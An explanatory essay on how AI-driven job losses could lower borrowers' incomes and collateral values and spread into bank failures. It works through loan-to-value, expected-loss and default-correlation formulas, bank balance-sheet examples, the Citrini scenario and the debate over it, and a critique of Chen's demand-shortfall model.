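# How automation shocks could spread through collateral values into financial instability

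## The chain from lost work to a credit crisis, and the terms it needs

When people lose their pay, some of them stop repaying their loans. Lenders guard against this by requiring collateral, an asset they may seize and sell if the borrower does not repay, such as the house behind a mortgage or the building behind a commercial loan. This protects them as long as the asset keeps its value. An AI displacement shock, meaning a rapid loss of labor income because AI does paid work that people used to do, could reduce both borrowers' income and the value of the collateral, because the salaries that cover loan payments also support house prices, and the people who earn them occupy the offices. If the resulting losses weaken enough banks, credit becomes scarce for everyone, including people whose work AI cannot do.

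The full chain is hypothetical, but lenders have seen each of its links in ordinary recessions, and the terms they use to measure the damage also apply here.

### One city, step by step

In a hypothetical metropolitan area that depends on office work such as insurance claims, bookkeeping, customer support and software, employers find over eighteen months that AI agents can do much of this work, and they cut 60,000 jobs. Most of the people who lose their jobs have severance pay or savings, so the loan data show no change at first. When that money runs out, some households start missing mortgage payments, and others put their homes up for sale before they fall behind. There are few buyers, because the people who would normally be moving to a bigger house are worried about their own jobs, and prices slowly fall.

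The same employers need less office space and let their leases lapse. An office building is worth roughly what its future rents are worth, so the buildings lose value too, and when an owner's loan comes due, no bank will lend the old amount against the lower value. The local banks that lent to the households often lent to the landlords as well, and they write off part of both kinds of loan. To protect their remaining equity, they turn down applications they would have accepted a year earlier, such as a loan for a restaurant's second branch or a builder's credit line. The restaurant and the builder lay off workers. Those workers spend less, even though they didn't lose their jobs to AI, and the cycle repeats with a new set of households.

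This cycle can be interrupted at several points. Displaced workers may find new jobs before their savings run out, or unemployment benefits may cover the mortgage in the meantime. A household that owes much less than its house is worth can sell and repay in full. A bank with plenty of equity can absorb the losses and keep lending. The harm from a given number of job losses depends largely on how many of these protections fail together.

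### What a lender stands to lose

The loan-to-value ratio is the amount owed divided by the current value of the collateral. A household that owes $320,000 on a $400,000 house has a ratio of 80%. If the house loses a fifth of its value, the ratio rises to 100% even though the household has borrowed nothing more.

To put a figure on the danger, banks use a formula that the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, set out in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005):

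Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × amount owed

The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a set time, usually a year. Loss given default is the share of the loan that the lender loses after selling the collateral. The current standards, published by the committee's host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), still use these components.

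Suppose the lender to the household above recovers 75% of the house's value after legal costs and a forced sale. The figures are invented.

| | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the house | $400,000 | $320,000 |
| Amount owed | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Lender recovers | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Loss given default | 6.25% | 25% |
| Probability of default | 1% | 4% |
| Expected loss | $200 | $3,200 |

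The price of the house fell by only a fifth, but loss given default rose fourfold because the household's equity, which had been absorbing most of the cost of a forced sale, is gone. The probability of default also rose fourfold. Either change alone would have raised the expected loss to $800. Together they raise it to $3,200, sixteen times the starting figure, which is the main reason to worry about a shock that reduces income and collateral values at the same time.

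A fall in value may also be permanent. A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value before the end of its expected life because technology, policy or demand has changed. For example, an office tower built to last sixty years is stranded if no tenant will pay a useful rent for it in its fifteenth year. A lender can wait for prices to recover from an ordinary slump, but waiting does little to improve a loan secured by a stranded building.

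Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and charge borrowers for them. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, gives the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people, expects five of them to repay nothing, and breaks even by charging interest of just over 5%. The trouble comes from losses above the expected level. The causes the primer lists include a fall in the value of the property securing a loan between the loan and the default, and a bank's failure to foresee how many borrowers would default at the same time. Both may have contributed to losses in 2007–08, and a displacement shock could cause both again.

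Lenders call the second of these default correlation, the degree to which borrowers default together because of a common cause. According to the Basel Committee note, individual misfortunes such as a divorce or an illness tend to cancel out in a large pool of small loans, so total losses move with events that affect many borrowers at once. The committee also cautions that long-run average loss rates can understate losses in a downturn, when collateral may be worth less. It therefore requires banks that estimate their own loss given default to use downturn figures where losses are higher in bad times. Those figures help only to the extent that the next downturn resembles earlier ones, and large-scale job losses among well-paid office workers would be a new pattern.

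### Two ways for a bank to fail

Suppose that a local bank holds 1,000 mortgages like the one above, along with other loans. Its balance sheet, in millions of dollars, might look like this:

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 100 | Deposits | 920 |
| Home loans | 320 | Capital | 80 |
| Office loans | 280 | | |
| Business loans | 300 | | |
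| Total | 1,000 | Total | 1,000 |

Capital here means the shareholders' own money, including profits that the bank has kept. As Farag and colleagues stress, it is a source of funding, not a reserve in a vault, and the bank has already lent it out or invested it. It is useful because nobody can demand it back. When a loan goes bad, the bank's assets and capital shrink by the same amount, while the depositors' claims stay the same.

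After the shock, the expected loss on the home loans is $3.2 million, which this bank can easily absorb. For the bank to fail, losses have to spread to its other loans. If 30% of the office loans and 25% of the business loans default, and the bank recovers half of each, it loses another $79.5 million. The total loss of $82.7 million exceeds its capital, so the bank is insolvent, meaning that it owes depositors more than its assets are worth. Those default rates are harsh, and the example suggests that mortgages alone would rarely cause a bank in this position to fail.

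Supervisors would step in well before that point. They watch the capital ratio, which is a bank's loss-absorbing equity divided by its risk-weighted assets. The main version is called CET1, for common equity Tier 1. Risk weights make a safe asset count for less than a risky one. If cash and government bonds are weighted at 0%, home loans at 35% and the other loans at 100%, this bank has risk-weighted assets of $692 million and a capital ratio of 11.6%. A bank whose ratio has dropped too low can raise new equity, which is hard in a crisis, or hold fewer risky assets, which in practice means lending less.

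A bank can also fail without any bad loans. Suppose every borrower is paying on time, but depositors ask for $150 million this week. The bank has $100 million in cash and bonds, and the rest of its money is in loans that run for years. Unless it can find the other $50 million, it defaults on its depositors.

The bank could sell loans, but a hurried seller gets a poor price, so a shortage of cash can turn into a shortage of capital. At a discount of 20%, the bank must sell $62.5 million of sound loans to raise the $50 million, and the $12.5 million loss comes out of its capital. If depositors want to withdraw $420 million, a little under half of their deposits, the bank must sell $400 million of loans, and the loss uses up all $80 million of its capital.

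Doubts about a bank's capital can also cause a run. Depositors with such doubts have good reason to withdraw early, because those who wait may get back only what the government guarantees. The danger is greatest with uninsured deposits, the part above the guaranteed limit. A central bank can stop the spiral by lending the bank cash, so that it doesn't have to sell its loans at a bad price. But this lending can't make up the losses of a bank whose borrowers have actually stopped paying.

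### Displacement is not the same as a bust

Lenders could also lose money in an AI investment bust, in which AI companies and data centers lose value because AI earns less than investors expected. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated that AI-related bond issuance by large technology companies (hyperscalers) would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or around 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that disappointing news about AI adoption could lower expectations of corporate earnings and spread across markets. A bust would first hurt the owners of AI companies and those who lend to them, whereas a displacement shock starts with employees and their lenders.

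An AI bust and a displacement shock could push share prices and interest rates in opposite directions. In a bust, the shares of AI companies fall. Interest rates would probably fall too, because AI investment increases the demand for capital, and that demand would shrink if the investment stopped. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) noted that this investment may be adding to upward pressure on real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world. A displacement shock happens only if AI works. Companies that sell AI, or use it to cut their payroll, could then earn more, so share prices might rise while employment falls, and the rush to build more data centers would keep real interest rates up.

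The argument about displacement is based on reasoning, not observation, and there is a fair case against it. Households that have lost their salaries buy less, and most companies ultimately depend on household spending, so a few AI companies might gain while retailers and banks drag the wider market down. A central bank facing a slump would also cut its policy rate. Whether rates fall matters for the chain because lower rates reduce the payments on many loans and make houses and offices easier to finance, which supports collateral values when incomes fall. That relief would probably follow a bust but might not follow a displacement shock.

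Both shocks could happen. AI may be able to replace a claims handler and still earn its makers less than investors expected, if competition drives its price down. A bust could then cause a recession, which may be when employers are most likely to replace people.

### How the question reached regulators

Gita Gopinath, then the second-ranking official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a similar warning at a summit in Switzerland on May 30, 2024. Official work up to then had mostly studied AI inside finance, such as trading models that all sell at once or banks that depend on the same software supplier. Her speech, *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), also covered trading models but began with jobs. She argued that companies can afford to invest in automation and keep their workers in good times, but cut costs and let the workers go in a downturn. She cited research by the economists Nir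 Jaimovich and Henry Siu, which found that nearly 90% of US job losses from automation since the mid-1980s came in the first year of a recession.

She said AI would raise the share of jobs at risk in advanced economies to an estimated 30%, including skilled office jobs, and that record numbers of unemployed people could struggle to repay their debts. Governments with high debts and low growth would have less room to help. She asked policymakers to consider a wide range of scenarios for employment, productivity and financial stability, and said she was describing "a significant risk, not making a prediction". In November of that year, she repeated that AI would not replace workers on a large scale until a recession struck (Fortune, 2024).

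The evidence behind the speech is uneven. The finding on the timing of job losses comes from past recessions and mostly concerns routine work. The speech covers the step from unemployment to unpaid debts, on which a credit crisis depends, in one sentence and without an estimate. *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI's potential* (Ma, 2024) reported the official's call for "AI-proofing the global economy", but the speech left the question for lenders largely unanswered.

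Official bodies were slow to take up this idea. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) again dealt mainly with AI inside finance, whose effects they considered more direct and less speculative. They acknowledged that upheaval in labor markets could make it harder for borrowers to service their debts. But they were cautious because manufacturing had shrunk from nearly a third of US employment in 1948 to about 8.5% with almost no effect on the share of the population in work. That is a serious point about the long run, but a year or two of lost income can be enough to cause a credit crisis, and an employment ratio that looks steady over 75 years can include some very bad years.

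The displacement scenario drew wide attention in 2026, partly because the research firm Citrini published an imagined account of an AI-driven slump. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the central bank would war-game such a shock. But the frontier AI chapter in the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) dealt mainly with cyberattacks and described the other ways AI could affect financial stability as "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative".

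## How AI adoption could reduce labor income and spending

AI could cause credit losses across a whole country only if it reduced incomes quickly and by a lot, and if nobody else spent the money that employers used to pay in wages. Two attempts to work out how this might happen appeared early in 2026: a piece of financial fiction and an academic model that shares much of its vocabulary.

### The Citrini scenario

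Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), published on February 22, 2026, is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The introduction calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Share prices dipped the week it was published, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo had helped cause the dip, perhaps the first time a self-published work of fiction had done so.

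In Citrini's scenario, companies lay off office workers in early 2026, their profit margins widen, and they put the savings into more AI. One example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs are $15 million lower, which is why weak sales don't slow adoption in this scenario. Citrini describes a loop "with no natural brake", in which companies whose customers have less to spend buy more AI to protect their margins, and more people lose their jobs.

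In the memo's scenario, many of the people who lose their jobs find new ones at much lower pay. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and the influx of workers like her pushes down existing drivers' pay. High earners live on their savings for two or three quarters, so the damage shows up late in the official data. By the second quarter of 2027, the country is in recession. Labor's share of GDP, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% by 2028. Software companies default on their loans, and by the end of the memo it is unclear whether even the safest mortgages are sound.

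Spending falls sharply in Citrini Research's scenario because the layoffs hit the people who do most of the spending. Citrini attributes more than half of US consumer spending to the top 10% of earners. In the memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%, which is hard to reach through job losses alone. Citrini estimates that white-collar workers account for roughly 75% of discretionary spending, so if 2% of them stopped spending altogether, the direct loss would be about 1.5%. At least half of the fall would have to come from people who still have jobs but are saving because they are afraid of losing them. Households do behave this way in recessions, but the fear can fade quickly if a government responds well.

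### The objections

Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, replied two days later in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). He pointed out that unemployment was 4.28% and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts Flight's case, much of which is about the speed of AI adoption. New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. AI may be able to improve itself, but that doesn't make companies reorganize any faster. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now. The price of computing power would rise with demand until people became cheaper for some tasks.

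Higher computing prices may do little to slow this substitution. Citrini imagines an AI agent doing the product manager's work for $200 a month, a price that could rise 75-fold before the agent cost as much as she did. The $200 is an invented figure that leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work, so the real gap is probably much smaller. Still, computing would have to become a lot more expensive to stop the substitution.

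Flight's objection about where the money goes is more serious. Every dollar of output is income for somebody. If companies produce the same amount with fewer people, the wages they save turn into lower prices, which leave customers with more to spend, or into profits, which the owners spend, invest or pay in tax. Citrini calls output that never reaches households "Ghost GDP". Flight argued that it could sink the economy only if labor income collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing. This overstates what Citrini's argument requires, because demand falls if owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers would have and investment doesn't make up the difference.

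The economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong were also critical, though Armstrong later relayed a point in Citrini's favor from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". Technology may have eventually made workers richer, but that took decades, and households have to make their mortgage payments in the meantime.

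### Chen's model, step by step

In March, Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turned a similar story into equations. Chen, an engineer at New York University, presents the model as a stress test and not a forecast. Its main equation tracks labor's share of national income:

Change in labor's share = − (adoption × substitution) − (feedback × demand shortfall) + new tasks

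The first step is substitution, in which a company gives a task to AI because that costs less than paying a worker. The number of such tasks grows as AI improves. Adoption follows an S-curve that levels off at 80% of the tasks AI could do. Chen and Flight agree on the shape of the curve but disagree on how steep it is. At the speed Chen chose, adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 2.2 years, which is faster than most business technologies have spread. Chen uses this speed even in the mildest of the three main scenarios.

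The creation of new tasks that employ people, which economists call reinstatement, counteracts the loss of old tasks to automation. Chen assumes that reinstatement speeds up as AI improves, but less than proportionally, because training and reorganization take time. If AI becomes four times as capable, the part of reinstatement that depends on AI only doubles.

The feedback term makes a spiral possible. Workers who have lost pay spend less, so companies sell less than they expected and automate more to protect their margins. Chen sets the strength of this response at 0.30, so a 10% demand shortfall lowers labor's share by three percentage points a year.

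The size of the shortfall depends on how much households spend from each type of income. Chen assumes that they spend 85 cents of each dollar of labor income and 15 cents of each dollar of capital income (profits, interest and rent). Moving $100 from wages to profits therefore cuts consumption by $70.

Chen then considers how concentrated spending is among high earners. The top fifth of US earners account for 47–65% of consumption, depending on the survey, and Chen uses 59%. If they lost a tenth of their income and cut their spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by 4.7–6.5%, compared with 5.0% in the 2007–09 recession. But many could draw on savings for a while, and many own shares in the companies whose profits AI would raise.

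This leads to three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI removes old ones, labor's share holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly, labor's share falls, but it settles at a lower level as long as AI capability grows more slowly than some threshold rate. If capability grows faster than that, the feedback drives labor's share toward zero unless the government intervenes.

To see how likely each outcome might be, Chen ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorb the displaced workers and there is no crisis. In about 14% of the runs, demand falls short by more than 30%, which Chen counts as a crisis. This figure is a share of runs and would change if the parameters were drawn from different ranges, though Chen compares it to the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade. The 30% cutoff is extreme. US consumption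 fell by 17.1% during the lockdowns of 2020, so a slump could ruin many banks and still not count as a crisis in the model.

Chen's "rapid" scenario, in which AI capability grows by 20% a year, is closer to what lenders have seen before. Without a policy response, consumption falls by 5–12%. Chen compares this to the fall in 2007–09, but that took a year and a half, while the modeled fall takes ten years. Even a 12% fall over a decade averages a little over 1% a year, which is slow enough for many borrowers to pay down debt and for lenders to tighten their standards.

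The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose work supplies some of Chen's parameters, expects AI to add only about 0.7–1.6% to GDP over a decade. Chen's model gives similarly modest results when adoption is gradual, the feedback is close to zero and the concentration of spending is left out. The model produces a crisis only when adoption is fast, feedback is strong and spending is concentrated.

### Checking the model

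Chen's formula for the threshold, leaving reinstatement aside, is:

Threshold = (1 − βc) ÷ βc × f′

Here β is the strength of the feedback (0.30), c is the share of labor income that households spend (0.85), and f′ is how strongly substitution responds to the growth of AI capability (0.15). With these values, the threshold is 0.745 ÷ 0.255 × 0.15, or about 0.44, so AI capability would have to grow by more than about 44% a year to set off the spiral. Reinstatement raises the threshold further.

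Chen's three scenarios have growth rates of 5%, 20% and 40%, all below that level. Yet Chen calls the 40% scenario explosive and reports that labor's share collapses toward zero in the 20% scenario if the government does nothing. According to the formula, labor's share should instead settle at a lower value in both scenarios.

The formula's threshold also moves in the wrong direction when f′ changes. Doubling f′ to 0.30 doubles the threshold to 0.88, which implies that the spiral becomes harder to start when companies replace workers more readily as AI improves.

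The trouble seems to come from the proof. Chen considers what happens when labor's share moves slightly away from its resting level. The gap then grows or shrinks at a rate called the eigenvalue, written λ:

λ = −(d × f′ − ρ′ + βc)

In this equation, d is the level of adoption and ρ′ is how strongly reinstatement responds to AI capability. If λ is negative, the gap closes and the system is stable. More displacement makes d × f′ larger and λ more negative, so the equation implies that displacement stabilizes the economy. Chen concludes the opposite, that stability requires displacement not to be too large. The other signs look wrong too, since stronger feedback makes the system more stable and more responsive reinstatement makes it less stable. With Chen's values, λ is about −0.37 at full adoption, which is well within the stable range. Chen describes finding the threshold by setting λ to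 zero, but this cannot work because the growth rate of AI appears in λ only through f′, which Chen fixes at 0.15.

The main equation implies a different result. When labor's share dips, consumption falls, which widens the shortfall and lowers labor's share again. If companies don't revise their sales forecasts, this should add about 0.21 to λ (the feedback strength of 0.30 times the spending gap of 0.70) instead of subtracting 0.255. A dip could then feed on itself at any rate of AI progress unless something else held it back, such as companies lowering their forecasts or wages falling until workers were cheaper than AI. The printed proof summarizes a longer derivation in an online appendix, so the error may be in the summary, but the printed version doesn't show where the threshold is or whether there is one. The simulations may not have this problem, because a computer can solve the main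 equation year by year without using the threshold.

In Chen's spending equation, the spending rates for labor and capital income must add up to one, so a rate of 0.85 for labor income forces a rate of 0.15 for capital income. The research Chen cites puts the rate for capital income at 0.30–0.40. At 0.35, moving $100 from wages to profits would cut consumption by $50 instead of $70, and the feedback in the simulations would be weaker. Chen acknowledges this and defends the choice as suitably cautious for a stress test.

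A spending rate of 0.15 for capital income looks too low. With that rate and labor's share at 56%, Chen's equation implies that consumption makes up 54% of output, but the actual figure is 68%. A rate of 0.35 raises the estimate to 63%. Taxes and government transfers complicate the comparison.

Chen also points to the velocity of money, or how often a dollar changes hands, which has fallen by 36% since 1997. Chen sees this as consistent with income moving from workers to owners. But in Chen's formula, the whole decline in labor's share of income since 1960 would reduce velocity by only about 15%. Most of the drop must have other causes, and an obvious candidate is the large amount of money the Federal Reserve created after 2008.

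### What the labor market shows so far

Chen tested whether AI is already holding down pay by comparing wage growth across 22 broad occupation groups with different exposure to AI.

| Period | Wage growth for each extra unit of AI exposure | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 6.53 points lower | below 0.01 |
| 2015–2019, before generative AI | 3.86 points lower | below 0.01 |
| Difference between the periods | 2.68 points lower | 0.14 |

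The next row weakens the evidence in the top row. Pay in the exposed occupations was already growing more slowly before ChatGPT's release, and this earlier trend accounts for more than half of the later gap. If AI had no effect, a remaining difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about one. They also end in 2023, barely a year after ChatGPT's release. Labor shortages during the pandemic had raised pay fastest in low-wage jobs that AI hardly affects, which could also have widened the gap. Chen found no significant link between exposure and employment, and describing the displacement mechanism as "directionally supported", as Chen does, is a generous reading of these results.

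More recent figures, which Flight cited in February 2026, make it hard to argue that a displacement shock was under way at the time. Flight also drew on survey analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and described the daily use of generative AI at work as "unexpectedly stable". But there was no reason to expect a visible shock by then, because claims for unemployment benefits don't surge in Citrini's scenario until the third quarter of 2027.

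A shock could also begin without showing up in these figures. As Chen notes, employers can cut their wage bill by not hiring, and a job that is never advertised produces no layoff or benefit claim. This kind of shock is probably the least dangerous for lenders, at least at first, because people who can't find a first job rarely have a mortgage.

Labor's share of income has been falling, which is the direction Citrini feared. As Lichtenberg reports, Bank of America Institute analysts wrote in February that the share had fallen steadily while recent productivity gains went to profits.

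AI may have contributed to the decline in labor's share of income, but the decline began long before AI. The series that Chen uses has fallen about 19% from its 1960 peak. Labor's share can also fall while pay rises. If national income grows by 5% and wages by 3%, labor's share drops by about a percentage point, but the average borrower finds it easier to keep up with loan payments. Lenders have reason to worry when wages fall in dollar terms, which a decline in labor's share doesn't establish.

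### How long displaced workers earn less

Losing a job hurts a borrower's finances most when the next job pays less. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following decades, men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A displacement shock would create the conditions for these larger losses, because many people would be looking for work at once.

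Citrini's product manager fares much worse than this. She loses $135,000 a year, so her total losses would exceed 2.8 years of her old salary in less than four years. Such cases surely exist, but a scenario that treats hers as typical assumes losses far above the historical average.

Technological change seems to be one reason why earnings stay lower after job loss. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured technological change through the skills employers asked for in online job advertisements, and attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to it. Workers who lacked the skills their old occupation now required moved to lower-paid jobs that still used the skills they had.

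AI might not follow the same pattern. In some experiments Chen cites, AI helped beginners the most, which suggests it could make new skills easier to acquire. But it could also reduce what employers will pay for experience. Chen points out that the losses might then fall on mid-career workers, who tend to have the largest mortgages.

### What could make up for the lost income

Of the possible offsets to lost labor income, new kinds of work have the best record. Chen cites research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks have roughly made up for automation over long periods. Citrini acknowledges that bank teller employment rose for twenty years after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run, but argues that those new jobs needed people, while AI is also improving at the tasks displaced workers would move into. This worry is reasonable for office work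 but weaker for nursing or construction. Either way, Chen expects retraining and similar reforms to take three to ten years, and few households have enough savings to last that long.

Cheaper goods would help households but do less for their lenders. Suppose a household has an income of $8,000 a month and a fixed mortgage payment of $2,000. If its income and all prices fall by 20%, its income still buys as much as before, but what is left after the mortgage payment buys about 8% less. Its debt service cover, which is income divided by the loan payments due in the same period, drops from 4 to 3.2. Chen raises the same problem and adds that prices may not fall much anyway in housing, health care and education.

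AI investment is already adding to demand. In February, Flight put that investment at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. It pays for construction crews, power equipment and chips, and while it continues, it can keep total spending up even if office workers spend less. However, it does little for a laid-off claims handler or the bank that holds their mortgage.

Government transfers could reach such people directly if they came in time. In Chen's simulation of the rapid scenario, transfers worth about 10% of output keep labor's share above 40% if they begin within six months. If transfers are worth only 3% of output and take more than two years to arrive, labor's share falls by more than 40%. Chen estimates that new programs take one to three years to pass and set up. By Flight's figures, 10% of output would be around $3.25 trillion a year, five times what companies are spending on AI.

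Unemployment insurance pays out much faster, but states cap benefits well below a professional's salary and usually end them after about six months. The US government could also run short of money because it relies heavily on taxes on wages. In Citrini's scenario, its revenue falls 12% below projections just as more people need help. Politicians in the scenario propose a tax on AI computing to fill the gap, then argue about it while the slump deepens.

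A central bank can cut interest rates within weeks. Lower loan payments can prevent some defaults, even though, as Chen and Citrini both point out, lower rates don't bring back jobs that AI has taken. The more immediate concern is that inflation could keep the Federal Reserve from cutting. A week before the reply to Citrini, Flight (2026) argued in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that AI investment, lower immigration and tariffs were more likely to push inflation up than down in the near term. The investment boom that supports demand could therefore delay the rate cuts that borrowers would need. In Citrini's story, borrowers get some relief because the yield on ten-year government bonds, which mortgage rates tend to follow, falls from 4.3% to 3.2%. If inflation stayed high, real borrowers might lose the same income without getting that relief.

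## How lost income turns into loan defaults that arrive together

The number of displaced workers who default depends on how long they can live on savings, a partner's salary or help from relatives. The defaults endanger banks if enough of them come in the same year.

### Why people stop paying a mortgage

Economists have three theories of mortgage default. In a cash-flow default, the borrower loses income or faces a large bill and can no longer afford the payment. In a strategic default, the borrower can afford the payment but stops because the house is worth less than the loan (called negative equity, or being underwater). A double-trigger default happens only when the borrower can't afford the payment and selling the house wouldn't raise enough to repay the loan.

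The best evidence suggests that lost income causes most defaults by itself, rather than in combination with lower house prices. A displacement shock that cut pay and house prices together would create both triggers for default.

The theories are hard to tell apart because researchers can see house prices more easily than family troubles. A borrower who still earns a salary may have just paid for a divorce or a hospital stay, and researchers who don't know this will label the default strategic. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, addressed this problem with a comparison group of borrowers who defaulted even though their houses were worth more than their loans. These borrowers had no strategic motive, since they could have sold and kept the difference, so something else must have caused their defaults.

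The method compares how far income fell before default among borrowers with positive equity and among underwater borrowers. If it fell by an average of $1,000 a month in the first group and $940 in the second, about 6% of the underwater defaults would be strategic. The dollar amounts are invented, but 6% is the actual result. Bank records miss some life events in both groups, so comparing them largely removes the resulting error.

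Ganong and Noel used JPMorgan Chase records that link mortgages to bank account income for 3.2 million borrowers. Negative equity alone explained 6% of defaults by underwater borrowers, life events alone explained 70%, and the remaining 24% needed both. Earlier estimates of the share caused by negative equity alone had ranged from 30% to 70%, according to the Chicago Booth School of Business, where Noel works.

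Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey, to reconstruct family budgets from 2009 to 2013. They found that losing a job raised the tendency to default by the same amount as a 35% fall in home equity did. But they estimated that more than 38% of households in default could have paid without cutting their consumption, so many of these defaults may have been strategic.

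Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "could have paid." Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues reported in an earlier draft, *Unemployment, Negative Equity, and Strategic Default* (2013), that only 13.9% of defaulters had both negative equity and enough assets to make one month's payment. Someone who has lost a job and has $10,000 in the bank can pay this month but may still stop paying to keep money for food. Ganong and Noel would attribute that default to the lost job.

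Even so, most unemployed borrowers keep paying their loans. The 2013 draft estimated that unemployment raises the probability of default by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 3.9%. Adding the top of that range to the average gives about 17%, so roughly five in six unemployed borrowers avoided default during one of the worst housing markets on record. Assuming that every displaced worker defaults would therefore produce far too high an estimate.

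If lost income alone is usually enough to cause default, defaults could begin before house prices fall. Home equity protects the lender more reliably than the household, because a sale takes months and a family without a salary may struggle to rent somewhere else or qualify for a smaller mortgage.

### From an income cut to a default probability

Chen proposes a formula for the link between income and default:

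Probability of default = Φ(−ln r ÷ σ)

Here r is debt service cover, σ is the volatility of the borrower's income, and Φ is the standard normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability. The formula gives the probability that fluctuations over a year take income below the loan payments. In Chen's example, the borrower has cover of 1.5 and volatility of 0.20. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, or about two standard deviations, so the probability of a shortfall is about 2%.

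The middle column of the table applies the formula when every borrower takes the same pay cut. The right-hand column assumes that the same total loss comes from layoffs, that everyone laid off defaults, and that everyone else still has a 2% chance of default.

| Average fall in income | Default rate if everyone takes the cut | Default rate if some lose everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 7% | 12% |
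| 20% | 18% | 22% |
| 30% | 40% | 31% |

In the middle column, each further cut adds more defaults than the one before. Chen treats this acceleration as a mark of AI displacement, and argues that default risk in an ordinary recession rises roughly in a straight line. But defaults accelerate when employers save money by cutting everyone's pay, whereas layoffs raise defaults in proportion to the number of people laid off. The layoff figures are too high, since most unemployed borrowers in the survey by Gerardi and colleagues kept paying their loans.

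The curve in the middle column is steepest where ln r = −σ², which for this borrower means cover of about 0.96, or an income cut of 36%. At that point, 58% of such borrowers would default, and each further equal cut adds fewer defaults than the one before.

Default risk can rise even if average income stays the same. In Chen's example, an increase in income volatility from 0.20 to 0.30 raises the default probability from 2% to about 9%. Workers who move from a permanent job to short contracts at the same average pay would be in this position.

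Chen's example of a prime borrower is odd, because cover of 1.5 means that two-thirds of the borrower's income goes to lenders. A household with an income of $8,000 a month and a $2,000 mortgage payment has cover of 4. The formula gives this household almost no chance of default even if it loses half its income, which can't be right because the household also has to buy food.

A better measure would subtract unavoidable spending first. If taxes, food and other necessities take $5,000, the household has $3,000 left for a $2,000 payment, so its cover is 1.5 after all. If the household can't trim its other costs, a 10% pay cut then reduces cover to 1.1, a much larger drop than in Chen's version.

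The formula also leaves out savings, home equity and second earners, all of which reduce the risk. It can show how quickly a margin of safety can disappear, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

### Why defaults cluster

A bank with 1,000 borrowers who each have a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year expects about 20 defaults a year. If defaults were unrelated, the bank would see more than 35 in a year less than once in a thousand years. Actual loan losses vary much more than that because defaults are correlated.

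Bank capital rules account for this with a formula based on the work of the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek. In the model, each borrower's finances depend partly on a single common factor, usually understood as the state of the economy, and partly on personal luck. The correlation, written ρ, measures how much the common factor matters. The rules then ask what share of borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

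Bad-year default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × 3.09) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

PD is the average probability of default, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability into a distance from the average. The 3.09 is how many standard deviations below normal the economy is in that year. For a PD of 2%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.05. With a correlation of 0.15, the effect of the economy is 0.387 × 3.09, or 1.20, and adding it gives −0.86. Dividing by 0.92 gives −0.93, which Φ converts into a default rate of about 18% for that year.

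| Correlation | Default rate in a typical year | Default rate in a 1-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 1.3% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 0.7% | 33% |

All three groups of borrowers have the same long-run average default rate of 2%. The group with the most correlated defaults has the fewest in a typical year, because its defaults are concentrated in bad years. A lender that judged its borrowers by a run of quiet years could easily mistake this group for the safest.

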